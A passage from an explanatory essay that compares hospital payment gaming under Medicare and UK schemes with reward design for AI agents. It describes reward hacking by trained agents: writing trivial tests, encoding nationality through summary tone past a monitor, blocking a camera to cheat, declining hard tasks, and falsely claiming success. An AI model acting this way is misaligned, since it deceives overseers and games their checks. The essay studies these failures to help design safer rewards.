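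A vendor can also select clients by offering a fixed price per resolution only to companies with simple enquiries. This is selection on levels, as when hospitals stayed in bundled payment because their costs were already low.

Choosing among benchmarks has a similar effect. Suppose two agents are equally good, and the measured gap between them varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a vendor runs ten independent benchmarks and publishes only its best result, its agent will appear to lead by about 3 points on average. A buyer can guard against this by asking for the results of every benchmark the vendor ran, or by naming the benchmark in advance.

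### Comparing results at fixed difficulty

The basic check is to compare agents on tasks of the same difficulty and count the tasks each one declined. Here are two agents that each received 100 easy and 100 hard tasks:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved / attempted | 80 / 100 | 80 / 100 |
| Hard tasks solved / attempted | 30 / 100 | 6 / 20 |
| Success rate on attempted tasks | 55% | 72% |
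| Share of all 200 tasks solved | 55% | 43% |

The new agent has a higher success rate on the tasks it attempts only because it declined 80 hard ones. At each level of difficulty it succeeds as often as the old agent, and it completes fewer tasks overall.

The difficulty rating should come from information that neither the agent nor the vendor can influence, as Alexander used illnesses recorded before the current admission. A developer could use an older model's success rate or the time a skilled person needed. But New Jersey's doctors still found healthier patients within each severity level, and an agent may find the easier tasks within each difficulty band. It is safer to draw some tasks at random and require the agent to attempt them all. A buyer can do the same by sending each vendor a random sample of real enquiries and counting every one in the result, including those the agent hands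 to staff.

A developer can also rerun the declined tasks without the option to decline. If the agent solves only a few, it was probably right to decline. If it solves most of them, the reward for declining is too high.

During training, the developer should record the success rate for each task as well as the average. The developer should list tasks with no successes separately and have the agent retry them at intervals, since some will become learnable as the agent improves.

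## Where the rewarded episode begins and ends

A hospital can accept every patient, record each illness honestly and still earn more by choosing when a case starts or stops. Every unit of payment has boundaries, such as a weight threshold, a day or a discharge. Where the payment changes sharply at a boundary, cases tend to pile up on the better-paid side, which economists call bunching. German birth weights bunched because staff changed the recorded weights, but hospitals can also change the care itself by ending it on a profitable day.

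### A payment that jumps on one day

Medicare has a separate category for long-term care hospitals, whose patients stay at least 25 days on average. Nearly all of these patients arrive from an ordinary hospital. Until 2002, Medicare paid long-term care hospitals their estimated costs for each day. It then phased in a single price per stay, but kept a daily payment for short stays because officials worried that hospitals would collect the full price and discharge patients after a few days. A stay stopped counting as short at five-sixths of the average length for the patient's diagnosis category, usually around day 23.

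Each of these rules was sensible, but together they made payment jump on a single day of the stay. *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2018) reports that a hospital earned about $1,380 a day up to the threshold, an extra $13,625 (about ten days' pay) on the threshold day, and nothing for any day after that.

In Medicare's records from 2007 to 2012, when the payment cliff was fully in force, the share of stays that ended on a given day rose from about 2 per cent just before the threshold to 9 per cent on the threshold day, and stayed high for another seven to ten days. From 2000 to 2002, when payment rose steadily with each day, there was no such spike.

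The extra patients who left at the threshold were healthier than those who had left earlier. More of them went home or to a less intensive facility, rather than back to an ordinary hospital, and fewer died in the month after leaving. But among patients who went home or to less intensive care, those who left at the threshold cost Medicare about $20,000 afterwards, and those who left just before it about $10,000. Hospitals seem to have been releasing only their healthiest and sickest patients before the threshold, and keeping those in between until the large payment arrived.

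Einav and colleagues found no sign that the delays changed how many patients died, although 30 per cent of these patients die within 90 days of admission. They followed patients wherever they went, and the daily death rate of about 0.6 per cent did not change at the threshold. Medicare also moved the threshold for many diagnoses by a day from one year to the next. Each day added to the threshold lengthened the average stay by 0.3 days, with no detectable effect on deaths. The clearest harm was to Medicare's budget, but neither test could detect a gain or loss in comfort or mobility, and some kinds of patient may have fared worse than the average.

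### Planning for the threshold

A hospital that thought only about today's payment would behave differently. It would release patients at the usual rate until the day before the threshold, then suddenly hold on to everyone for the large payment. The records show no sudden drop in discharges on that day, because hospitals were already holding on to patients well in advance. In simplified form, the reason to keep a patient on day t is

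incentive on day t = V × probability that the patient is still there on the threshold day

where V is the profit from reaching the threshold. If V is $10,000 and the hospital has a 2 per cent chance each day of losing the patient, through death or a relapse for instance, then ten days beforehand the incentive is already about $8,200.

Einav and colleagues built a fuller model of this kind, in which patients' health changes from day to day and hospitals care about patients as well as money. They used it to predict what would happen under contracts without a jump:

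| Contract | Change in Medicare's total payments per admission | Change in average stay | Change in hospital profit per admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher daily rate, same maximum | +$74 | −1.9 days | +$2,441 |
| Same daily rate, lower maximum | −$12,456 | −4.5 days | −$7,030 |
| Daily rate up to one day past the old threshold, set to keep revenue the same if behaviour did not change | −$2,127 | Almost −2 days | +$315 |

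The second contract saves the most, but the model predicts that hospitals would lose money under it, so some might close or cut the quality of care. The third saves Medicare 4.4 per cent and leaves hospitals slightly better off, because they no longer spend money keeping patients just to reach the threshold. These predictions assume that the set of patients stays fixed and that the new contracts would not affect deaths. Still, they suggest that a payer can remove much of the waste by smoothing the jump in payment at the threshold, without paying less generously.

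### Moving care out and splitting cases

A provider can also shift work outside the episode it is paid for. A hospital paid one price per stay saves money by discharging patients early, because someone else then pays for the rest of their recovery. The rise in patients discharged in unstable condition after 1983 fits this incentive, as does the rise in blood transfusions when dialysis clinics had to pay for their own anaemia drugs.

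Long-term care hospitals exist because of such a boundary. Medicare exempted 40 of them from the 1983 reform because they could not have survived on a fixed price meant for short stays. By the time of the study there were more than 400, about half of them inside or on the campus of an ordinary hospital. This growth doesn't prove that ordinary hospitals were unloading patients, because new long-term hospitals had another way to profit. Medicare based their payments on their costs in their first years, so they could start out inefficient and then improve. Separately, Einav and colleagues found that when a long-term hospital opened in an area, many of its patients would otherwise have gone to a nursing facility. Medicare paid about $1,391 a day for the long-term hospital and $507 for nursing or rehabilitation facilities. Patients were therefore moving into a category of care with higher payments,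 with no measurable effect on deaths.

Hospitals can also earn more from the same patient by splitting one case into several. A patient who stays 46 days might earn a long-term hospital about $34,300. Two stays of 23 days, with a brief return to the ordinary hospital in between, could earn twice that. If a long-term hospital is located within an ordinary one, and more than 5 per cent of the patients it sends there come back, Medicare pays for the two stays as one. This rule shows that regulators took the risk seriously, but not how often hospitals split stays. The evidence for splitting is much weaker than for bunching.

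### Thirty days or ninety

A payer can make moving and splitting less profitable by extending the episode beyond discharge. Medicare has chosen 30 days for its current test of five kinds of surgery and 90 days for the nationwide joint-replacement bundle. It is hard to tell which length is better by comparing programmes because, as Zhou, Buxbaum and Ryan point out, the current test differs from the earlier voluntary programme, which used 90 days, in the hospitals and cases it covers as well as in the length of its window.

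A longer window captures more of the harm a hospital causes, but also more unrelated illness. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, poor surgical care sends six back to hospital within 30 days and a total of eight within 90. Unrelated illnesses send back another three every 30 days. Extending the window from 30 to 90 days then adds two readmissions caused by poor care and six caused by unrelated illness.

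The payer can build the average cost of unrelated admissions into the target price, but not their variation from year to year. If each admission costs $15,000 and they occur independently, chance alone would typically move the average cost at a hospital with 100 patients by about $260 per patient with a 30-day window and $450 with a 90-day one. Both figures exceed the $250 that hospitals saved on average under the compulsory joint-replacement bundle. With 1,000 patients, the variation falls to about $80 and $140. A 90-day window is therefore easier to justify for large hospitals and for operations whose complications take weeks to appear. Whatever the window's length, the hospital also gains by postponing expensive care until the day after it ends.

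### The edges of an agent's attempt

Chen and colleagues define an episode as an AI agent's attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time-out. The time-out is the ending most likely to create a sudden drop in reward. Suppose an agent has ten turns left and a 30 per cent chance of finishing the job for a reward of 1. It gets 0.4 if it hands in its unfinished work now, but nothing if it runs out of turns. Handing in the work now has a higher expected reward (0.4 against 0.3), so training encourages the agent to stop early.

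The developer can remove the cliff by scoring whatever work exists when time runs out. Carrying on is then worth at least 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, as long as the last ten turns don't make the work worse. If many attempts end just below the limit, the developer should read the work the agents submit.

Some harm appears only after the reward. An agent might speed up a program by keeping old results in memory and pass every test, but the program crashes after three days when the memory fills up. If the program can run in simulation, the developer can extend the rewarded episode by running it through a simulated week before giving the reward. Running the same week with and without the agent's change, and rewarding the difference, also removes much of the noise that is a problem for Medicare. These simulations take more computing, and they don't work for harms that depend on how real people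 react over months.

Developers also have to decide where one step ends and the next begins. The model that Cheng and colleagues trained put all its work into one enormous step when its reward penalized extra steps. Dividing the work in advance gives the agent less control over where steps begin and end. *DeepTool* (2026) describes a method that divides an expert's trajectory into steps and trains the model on each one separately, starting from the expert's earlier steps. This keeps the model's early mistakes from affecting its training on later steps, but it also gives the model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

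A grader does not have to label every step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a scale with a label every k steps. At k = 1, nearly every step has a label, and when k equals the length of the task, only the outcome does. If a developer used these labels as rewards and always graded the tenth step, an agent could learn to make its work look best at that step. Choosing the graded steps at random would avoid this.

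Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a session with an episode, since one attempt at a long task can span many sessions. If each session earns its own reward, an agent gains by making the work look finished at the end of each one and leaving the difficulties for the next. A vendor paid per resolved enquiry can similarly charge twice when a customer comes back with the same problem. The client could copy Medicare's rule and count a repeat enquiry within, say, two weeks as part of the first. These are predictions from the incentives, and experiments would have to establish how strongly agents respond.

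### MONA: rewarding one step at a time

Extending the episode gives an agent more reason to account for late consequences, but also more room to set up a trick in one step and be rewarded for it in another. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed shortening it instead. Their method, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), trains an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step.

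In ordinary training with step rewards, an action gets credit for the reward at its own step, r_t, and for every later one. MONA replaces all the later rewards with an overseer's judgment, f_t, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, so the agent learns to choose the action with the highest

r_t + f_t

The overseer, who may be a person or another model, considers the likely later effects of the agent's action but doesn't see what the agent does next. A payer can't stop a hospital from taking into account a payment ten days away, but a developer can come close to doing this with an agent by never letting the later reward strengthen the earlier action.

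The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which the trick takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In their first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a small programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The tests counted for a tenth as much as the code.

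Suppose an agent earns 0.1 for writing correct tests, whether thorough or trivial, and its code then passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, the total reward is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 with thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with trivial ones, so the agent is pushed towards trivial tests. With MONA, writing the tests earns 0.1 either way, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial ones, even if the overseer doesn't notice that they are trivial.

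After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Across ten training runs for each method, the MONA agent earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. The setting was somewhat artificial because Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement.

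In the second experiment, an agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the "right" decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. After ordinary training, the agent scored above 0.4, while a monitor checking for mentions of nationality found almost none. The agent had learned to describe the same facts more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its performance.

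The third experiment was a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the game. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the original team's released data. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of games and played as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, it never cheated and played as intended in 99.9 per cent. MONA also stopped the cheating in an agent that cheated every time at the start of training, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

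### What the overseer must not see

MONA works only if the approval does not depend on what actually happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using the result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. The step rewards that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie derived from replays have the same weakness, because a step that sets up a trick raises the measured chance of success and so earns a reward.

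Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest kind, the overseer works out how they would finish the task themselves and approves only steps that would help. In a slightly looser kind, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful a step will be to an agent that carries on by itself. If the overseer instead watches the real result and rewards the step accordingly, MONA becomes ordinary training.

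This restriction can make agents less capable. With a perfect overseer, MONA would find the best possible strategy, and with an expert's forecasts it does at least as well as the expert. But an agent trained with MONA won't learn a good plan that its overseer can't recognize as good. The standard example of such a plan is the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, since developers could probably still detect and correct cheating by those systems. That advice applies less as agents take on work that is harder to check.

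The method also doesn't prevent tricks that fit inside one step. The programming agent could still have written code that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) shows how persistent such tricks can be. In one experiment, a grader scored each of a model's replies in a conversation, and the reward was the average score. The scores kept rising, but the model's results on a separate test improved and then fell, partly because the model had learned to pack several questions into one reply. It had learned the same trick when trained on single replies. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it.

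A developer can also compromise by letting the agent look a few steps ahead. In the grid game, a longer horizon made up for an overseer's poor foresight, but the agent cheated again when the horizon was too long. The safe range was wider when blocking the camera took more steps. In real work, nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest way to cheat will take, so the developer has to guess cautiously.

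The overseer in the grid game had nearly perfect information, because the researchers calculated its approval from a strategy that already played correctly. Heath replaced this overseer with a simple model trained to predict whether a move would lead to intended play or to cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. The runs were short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings were run only once. An agent this weak has little opportunity to cheat, so these results don't yet show whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer once the agent becomes competent.

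## Adding audits and quality measures

When hospitals game a single price per case, payers usually keep the price and add checks, such as penalties for bad results, bonuses for recommended care, or audits. AI developers do much the same when they add a second grader or a spot check to an outcome reward. In health care, most of these checks partly worked, but they also gave providers something new to game.

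### Medicare's readmission penalties

A hospital paid per stay earns a second payment when a patient comes back. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, therefore authorized Medicare to penalize hospitals whose patients returned too often within 30 days. The penalties began in October 2012 and at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. They cost hospitals about $500 million a year, according to Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, a note by the economist Atul Gupta.

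The penalty for each extra readmission was steep. For every 1 per cent by which readmissions exceeded a threshold, the hospital lost 1 per cent of its revenue from that condition. For example, a hospital might treat 100 heart failure patients at $10,000 each and have a threshold of 20 readmissions. A 21st readmission would put it 5 per cent over, so it would lose 5 per cent of $1 million, or $50,000. Gupta puts the usual penalty per extra readmission at five to six times the payment for a stay.

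Readmissions fell, and early studies found the largest declines where hospitals had the most to lose. But *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Does It Do Any Good* (2019), a commentary in a medical journal, describes a reporting change that complicates this result. Medicare adjusts readmission rates for how ill patients are. Just after the law passed, Medicare let hospitals list up to 24 accompanying illnesses instead of 8. Suppose 20 of 100 patients return and Medicare expected 20, so the ratio of actual to expected readmissions is 1. If longer lists of illnesses raise the expected number to 22, the ratio drops to 0.91 even though the same 20 patients returned.

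Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Michigan estimated that coding changes could explain 63 per cent of the reported reduction in readmissions, according to *Hospital readmission reduction* from the university's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation. Much of the change in coding may have been honest, since hospitals could now record real illnesses that the form previously had no room for.

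Other comparisons cast doubt on how much the penalties reduced readmissions. *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions* found that readmissions for heart attack and heart failure also fell among people aged 40 to 64, whom the programme did not target. Hospitals may have improved care for everyone, or readmissions may have been falling anyway.

Gupta's *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021) is more favourable. He compared hospitals that had more reason to fear a penalty with those that had less, and attributed two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to hospitals' responses. He put about half down to better care. An earlier version of the paper explains that the other mechanism he studied was a change in whom hospitals admitted. A patient who returns to the emergency department and goes home without being formally admitted does not count as a readmission.

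His figure of two-thirds and Ibrahim's 63 per cent can both be roughly right. Every hospital got the extra space for diagnoses at the same time, so a comparison between hospitals largely cancels out its effect.

### The dispute over deaths

A hospital that avoids readmitting people might turn away some who need a bed. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues looked for this harm by comparing average death rates among Medicare patients in four periods between 2005 and 2015: two before the law, one between the law and the first penalties, and one after the penalties began. Deaths within 30 days of discharge rose among patients treated for heart failure or pneumonia. Among heart attack patients, they fell after the law was announced and did not change when the penalties began.

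Gupta again compared hospitals by their risk of a penalty. He predicted that risk from their quality and patients in 2006 and 2007, because a hospital penalized for one unlucky year would seem to improve afterward even if its care stayed the same. He found that the death rate for heart attack patients fell by about 0.45 percentage points at 30 days and 1.3 points at one year, though the 30-day estimate is only weakly significant. Deaths from heart failure and pneumonia did not change meaningfully.

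Penn LDI gives only Gupta's explanation of the disagreement, but an example can check its main point. Gupta counted deaths in hospital and Wadhera's main measure did not. Suppose that 5 of 100 patients die in hospital and 8 of the remaining 95 die soon after leaving, a rate of 8.4 per cent. Better care then keeps two of the five alive until discharge, but one of them dies soon after at home. Total deaths fall from 13 to 12, while the rate after discharge rises to 9.3 per cent (9 of 97). When Wadhera and colleagues counted all deaths within 45 days of admission, the increases for heart failure and pneumonia disappeared.

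The mix of patients admitted to hospitals had also changed. Medicare was auditing hospitals for unnecessary admissions in the same years, which discouraged them from admitting people who were only mildly ill. The patients they still admitted were sicker on average and more likely to die, regardless of the readmission penalties. Wadhera and colleagues said their method did not establish cause.

Gupta's design is the better test of whether the penalties caused deaths, and it gives little evidence that they did. But it compares eligible hospitals with one another, and all of them faced the threat of a penalty, so it can't detect harm that was equally common at all of them.

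### Paying British family doctors by checklist

In 2004 the United Kingdom introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which paid family practices for their scores on more than a hundred quality indicators. Many of these were process measures, such as whether a practice had checked a diabetic patient's blood pressure. The payments made up about a quarter of family doctors' income.

*Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England* (Campbell, Reeves and colleagues, 2009) examined records from 42 practices in 1998, 2003, 2005 and 2007. Care was already improving before the pay-for-performance scheme. Between 2003 and 2005 it improved faster for asthma and diabetes, but not for heart disease. By 2007 progress had slowed for all three, and the parts of asthma and heart care that earned no payment had got worse. Continuity of care also dropped when the scheme began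 and stayed lower. Practices everywhere joined at once, so the study had no comparison group, but Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this contrast between paid and unpaid care.

Practices could exclude patients from an indicator, for example if a treatment was unsuitable or the patient refused it. Without this option, a doctor would have a reason to press the treatment on people it might harm. But a practice that meets a target for 70 of 100 patients can also raise its score from 70 to 78 per cent by excluding 10 of the other 30.

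*Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (Doran, Fullwood and colleagues, 2008) found little evidence that doctors excluded patients improperly on a wide scale. The median practice excluded 5.3 per cent of patients. Doctors excluded more patients from targets for treatments and results than from targets for routine checks. Gaming could explain this difference, but so could honest practice, since nearly anyone can have a blood pressure check but not everyone can take a given drug.

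### What Medicare's auditors changed

In 2011 Medicare told four private audit firms to start looking for unnecessary hospital stays. Each firm covered one region, flagged suspicious claims with an algorithm, had a nurse or medical coder read the records, and kept 9 to 12.5 per cent of the improper payments it corrected. At the peak the firms audited 4 per cent of all admissions. A hospital that lost a case repaid the money but normally paid no fine.

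Some firms audited far more than others, so *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) compared neighbouring hospitals on opposite sides of a boundary between two firms' territories. Where a firm audited one percentage point more of a hospital's admissions in 2011, the hospital admitted about 2 per cent fewer patients by 2012. The reduction was mostly in stays of two days or less.

By 2015 that extra percentage point of auditing had cost Medicare about $88,000 per hospital and saved it $2.08 million, or $24 for each dollar spent. The saving would have been $29 per dollar if Medicare had kept all the money it demanded back instead of returning some in a settlement. In the lower estimate, 89 per cent of the savings came from admissions that hospitals stopped making, so a payer that counted only recovered money would have missed most of the benefit.

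Hospitals spent about $455,000 each on compliance, or $218 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this spending came in a single jump in 2011. Hospitals probably spent some of it on software that shows doctors whether an admission meets an insurer's rules. Admissions stayed low after Medicare cut back the audits, perhaps because hospitals kept the software.

To test whether the audits harmed patients, Shi used a 2013 rule that exempted a hospital stay from them if it spanned two midnights, counting from arrival in the emergency department. A patient who arrives at 1 a.m. is less likely to reach a second midnight than one who arrives at 11 p.m., so is more likely to be audited. After the rule began, hospitals in Florida became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit people who arrived after midnight. For patients of medium severity, the drop was about 5 percentage points, or a quarter.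 Neither group returned to hospital more often within 30 days. The Florida records did not include deaths after discharge, so the evidence that the audits did no harm is good but incomplete.

Most of the patients whom hospitals stopped admitting still stayed in hospital "for observation", which Medicare treats as outpatient care. The share kept for observation rose by the same 0.7 points. The audits therefore changed how these visits were classified more than where patients spent the night. Medicare also pays for observation, so its net saving may be smaller than the fall in inpatient payments.

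### When closing one channel opens another

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, built a simulated hospital called Medi-Sim to follow shifts like this. Its care teams can respond to a rule by changing their codes, the patients they accept, how long patients wait, the effort they put in, or their use of beds and other resources. Each team responds to a payoff of the form

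U = α · (revenue − cost) + β · health + θ · bonus − penalty for overload

where α and β are how much the team cares about money and patients' health. With both set to 0.5, more auditing cut the rate of upcoding from 0.636 to 0.001. But closing the coding channel more than doubled the teams' selection of low-complexity patients.

Suppose a complex patient costs a hospital $18,000 to treat, and the correct diagnosis pays $14,000. If the hospital exaggerates the diagnosis and collects $19,000, the payer overpays by $5,000, but the hospital makes $1,000 and has a reason to accept the patient. Once an auditor stops this upcoding, the hospital loses $4,000 on the patient and has a reason to send them elsewhere.

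The providers in Medi-Sim are formulas, not people or language models, and nobody has calibrated them to a real hospital system. The team also checked that the simulator reproduced nine known patterns, including that audits shift gaming elsewhere. The doubling therefore illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice.

The team then had a language model search for better rules. The best mixed policy had no upcoding, rejected half as many patients as the profit-oriented one and kept three-quarters of its funds. This doesn't show that a payer could cure displacement, because the search could also rewrite the formula the simulated coders used to choose their codes. The winning version of that formula included a huge penalty for large exaggerations, which changed the coders' own motives in a way no payer can change a hospital's.

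Real examples of displacement are easy to find, though care usually moves between categories of payment, as with the audited hospitals' observation stays and the extra transfusions after the dialysis reform. The closest real case to Medi-Sim is the shift in selection that Brown and colleagues found after Medicare began adjusting private plans' payments for illness.

For *Drivers and effects of DRG coding abuse based on hot cheese model*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 staff at five Chinese hospitals, who described several kinds of gaming. Besides upcoding, staff described placing unusually cheap cases in a milder category, where the fixed price would still be more than the hospital would receive if paid item by item. They also described leaving some complex cases in an "ambiguous" group, which the insurer later paid for item by item. The interviews show that hospitals have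 many ways to game payment, but not that blocking one led them to use another. None of the examples here shows hospitals turning complex patients away because auditors had checked their codes.

### Graders and rubrics under training

A rubric for an AI agent is a list of criteria that a grader scores separately, much like the British indicators. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of reward hacking that a single score combines many qualities, so a sound proof and an invented one may get the same mark. With separate scores, a grader can distinguish some of these cases.

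However, a rubric does not reward qualities it leaves out, and an agent may be able to exclude criteria from its score, much as patients can be excluded from a quality measure. An agent that meets seven of ten criteria scores 70 per cent. If it can declare two of the failed criteria "not applicable", it scores seven out of eight, or 88 per cent. The developer should decide which criteria apply before the agent starts.

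A second grader helps if its mistakes differ from the first one's. If each wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, both accept only 0.25 per cent. If they make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 5 per cent. Two models from the same family, or trained on the same labels, are likely to be closer to the second case. Training also pushes the agent towards answers that both graders wrongly accept.

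This search is what wears a judge out. A common training objective is the judge's score minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its original version. If training finds the best trade-off between the two, then for each possible answer

probability after training ∝ probability before × exp(score / β)

Suppose honest answers score 0.6 and a trick that fools the judge scores 1, but before training the model uses the trick only once in 1,000 answers. The judge will look excellent when tested on ordinary answers. Training with the same judge then raises the trick's share to about 5 per cent if β is 0.1, and to about 75 per cent if β is 0.05.

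Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large grader as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller graders on its labels. When they optimized a model against a smaller grader, that grader's score kept rising, while the large grader's score rose and then fell. Increasing the smaller grader's size or training it on more labels allowed more improvement before the decline.

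Retraining the judge on the new tricks can work for a while, but Wang and colleagues warn that when a judge and a model keep adapting to each other, they often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

In the mathematics models that Cheng and colleagues trained, one exploit replaced another as the scoring rule changed: first padding, then one enormous step, then only "Thank you". These were separate runs, so no single model moved through all three, but each rule determined which exploit earned a high reward.

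Developers may also want to grade the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but training on that reasoning can make it less informative.

### Why rare fines may fail in training

Spot checks take less work than grading everything closely, and they appear to have been effective in Medicare. Most of the savings Shi found came from hospitals that changed their plans because they expected more audits. A model that only repeats what has worked can't respond this way, because it learns only from the penalties it actually receives.

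Suppose a false claim of success earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and the developer audits 5 per cent of attempts and catches every lie among them. If a caught lie earns −F, lying earns 0.95 − 0.05F on average, so a penalty above 19 should be enough to make honesty earn more than lying.

A large fine for audited lies may not deter lying when training divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Take a group of eight attempts with four false claims and four honest failures. If the developer audits none of the lies, each lie gets an advantage of +1, for a total of +4. If the developer catches one, the total for the four lies can't fall below about −1.5, however large the fine, because a larger fine also raises the standard deviation. Training still encourages lying overall, because about 81 per cent of such groups contain no audited lie.

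In this example, the developer would have to audit about a quarter of attempts. Not dividing by the standard deviation also solves the problem, although very large, rare penalties can make training unstable. More frequent checks with moderate penalties are probably safer than rare checks with very large ones.

### Keeping checks useful

At least some audits should be random. A targeted audit finds more errors per case, but it can't show how common they are. In 2011, Medicare's private auditors manually reviewed claims they had chosen because they looked suspicious, and 37 per cent of those reviews found an overpayment. Medicare also runs one purely random audit, of about 50,000 claims per reporting period. *Upcoding in medicare* (Joiner, Lin and Pantano, 2024) uses this audit to compare errors across services. The audit put improper payments for hospital stays at 9.3 per cent of spending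 in 2011. Because its method stays the same, it can also show trends. Payments for stays that should have been outpatient care fell from 9.4 per cent of spending in 2013 to 2.3 per cent in 2019.

An AI developer can draw a random sample of attempts in the same way and have people or a stronger model examine them closely. The sample has to be large enough to catch rare problems. If an agent uses a trick in 1 per cent of attempts, a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and a sample of 300 has only a 5 per cent chance.

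Some measures should stay out of the reward. The auditors who run Medicare's random audit can't levy fines, so hospitals have less reason to prepare for it than for other audits. For a programming agent, project maintainers could judge a monthly sample of its changes, as long as the developer never trains on their verdicts. A developer who later adds those verdicts to the reward needs a new independent measure. Even using the verdicts to choose the best of 20 training runs makes them somewhat less independent, though far less so than training on them does.

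After each fix, the developer should look at nearby behaviour as well as the behaviour the fix was meant to stop:

| Fix | What it discourages | What to watch afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Independent difficulty ratings | Exaggerating how hard a task is | Hard tasks declined or left half done |
| A charge for each step | Padding | Skipped checks and unusually large steps |
| A penalty when a customer returns with the same problem | Closing enquiries too early | Returning customers recorded as new cases |
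| Marks for a complete final report | Leaving out obstacles | Longer reports with false or trivial details |

The cleanest way to test a fix is to copy the model just before applying it, then train one copy with the fix and one without, on the same tasks. Comparing the two copies on every behaviour in the table shows what the fix changed. Medicare could only approximate this test by comparing neighbouring hospitals, or patients who arrived just before midnight with those who arrived just after.

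## Combining step and outcome rewards, with a worked example

A payer can also combine the two methods, giving a provider a flat sum for the case and a smaller fee for each service. The economists Randall Ellis and Thomas McGuire made the classic argument for mixed payment in 1986. They considered a doctor who cares about patients but gives their benefit too little weight compared with profit. A flat price leads this doctor to provide too little care and a generous fee leads her to provide too much, so a mixture can work better than either.

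### Three tests out of five

Here is an invented example. A patient could have up to five tests, which would bring benefits worth 20, 12, 8, 5 and 2. Each costs the practice 6, so only the first three are worth doing. The doctor gives the patient's benefit half the weight of her own profit. She therefore does another test if

fee − 6 + 0.5 × benefit ≥ 0

| Payment | Tests done | Total benefit minus total cost |
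|---|---|---|
| Fee of 10 per test | 5 | 17 |
| Flat price only | 2 | 20 |
| Flat price plus a fee of 3 per test | 3 | 22 |

With a fee of 10, she profits from every test, so she does all five. With a flat price, each test costs her 6. She breaks even on the second test, since half of 12 is 6, and the example assumes that she does it. Half the benefit of the third test is only 4, so she stops after two. Any fee between 2 and 3.5 gets her to do the third test but not the fourth.

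In general, the fee per test should be (1 − α) × c, where α is the weight the doctor gives to the patient's benefit and c is the cost of a test. She then stops testing when the benefit of another test equals its cost. In this example the fee is 3, half the cost of a test. Newhouse's blend of fixed price and actual cost would pay the same amount with s at 0.5. The flat payment then only has to cover the other half.

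The payer needs a rough idea of how much doctors care about patients. A fee of 3 gets three tests from any doctor whose α is between about 0.38 and 0.6. No fee gets three tests from a doctor who cares only about profit, because she does none when the fee is below 6 and all five when it is above. Acquatella and colleagues describe a later model that allows for such differences between doctors when setting payment for expensive drugs.

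### Mixed payment in practice

Family doctors in Copenhagen used to receive a fixed sum per patient. In 1987 they began to receive fees for some services as well, and they provided significantly more of those services. This shows that adding fees to a flat payment can change what doctors do, but it doesn't show whether patients needed the extra care.

Medicare uses a mixture only for its costliest hospital cases, adding part of the actual cost to the fixed price. For the knee replacement priced at about $14,037, the hospital pays for all extra care until the total cost reaches about $54,434. After that, it pays only $200 of each additional $1,000.

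Suppose one patient in a hundred has complications that bring the cost to $154,434. The hospital would lose about $140,400 on that patient under the flat price alone, and the extra payment reduces the loss to about $60,400. Averaged over all hundred patients, the loss falls from $1,404 to $604 per patient, so the hospital has less reason to turn away people who might develop complications. But the hospital also has less reason to economize once a patient's costs pass the threshold.

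### Why an agent might need a mixture

The doctor in the example needs a fee because she pays for each test and undervalues its benefit. An AI agent normally faces no penalty for taking a step, so an outcome reward already favours any step that raises its chance of success. Ellis and McGuire's reason for adding a fee therefore mostly doesn't apply.

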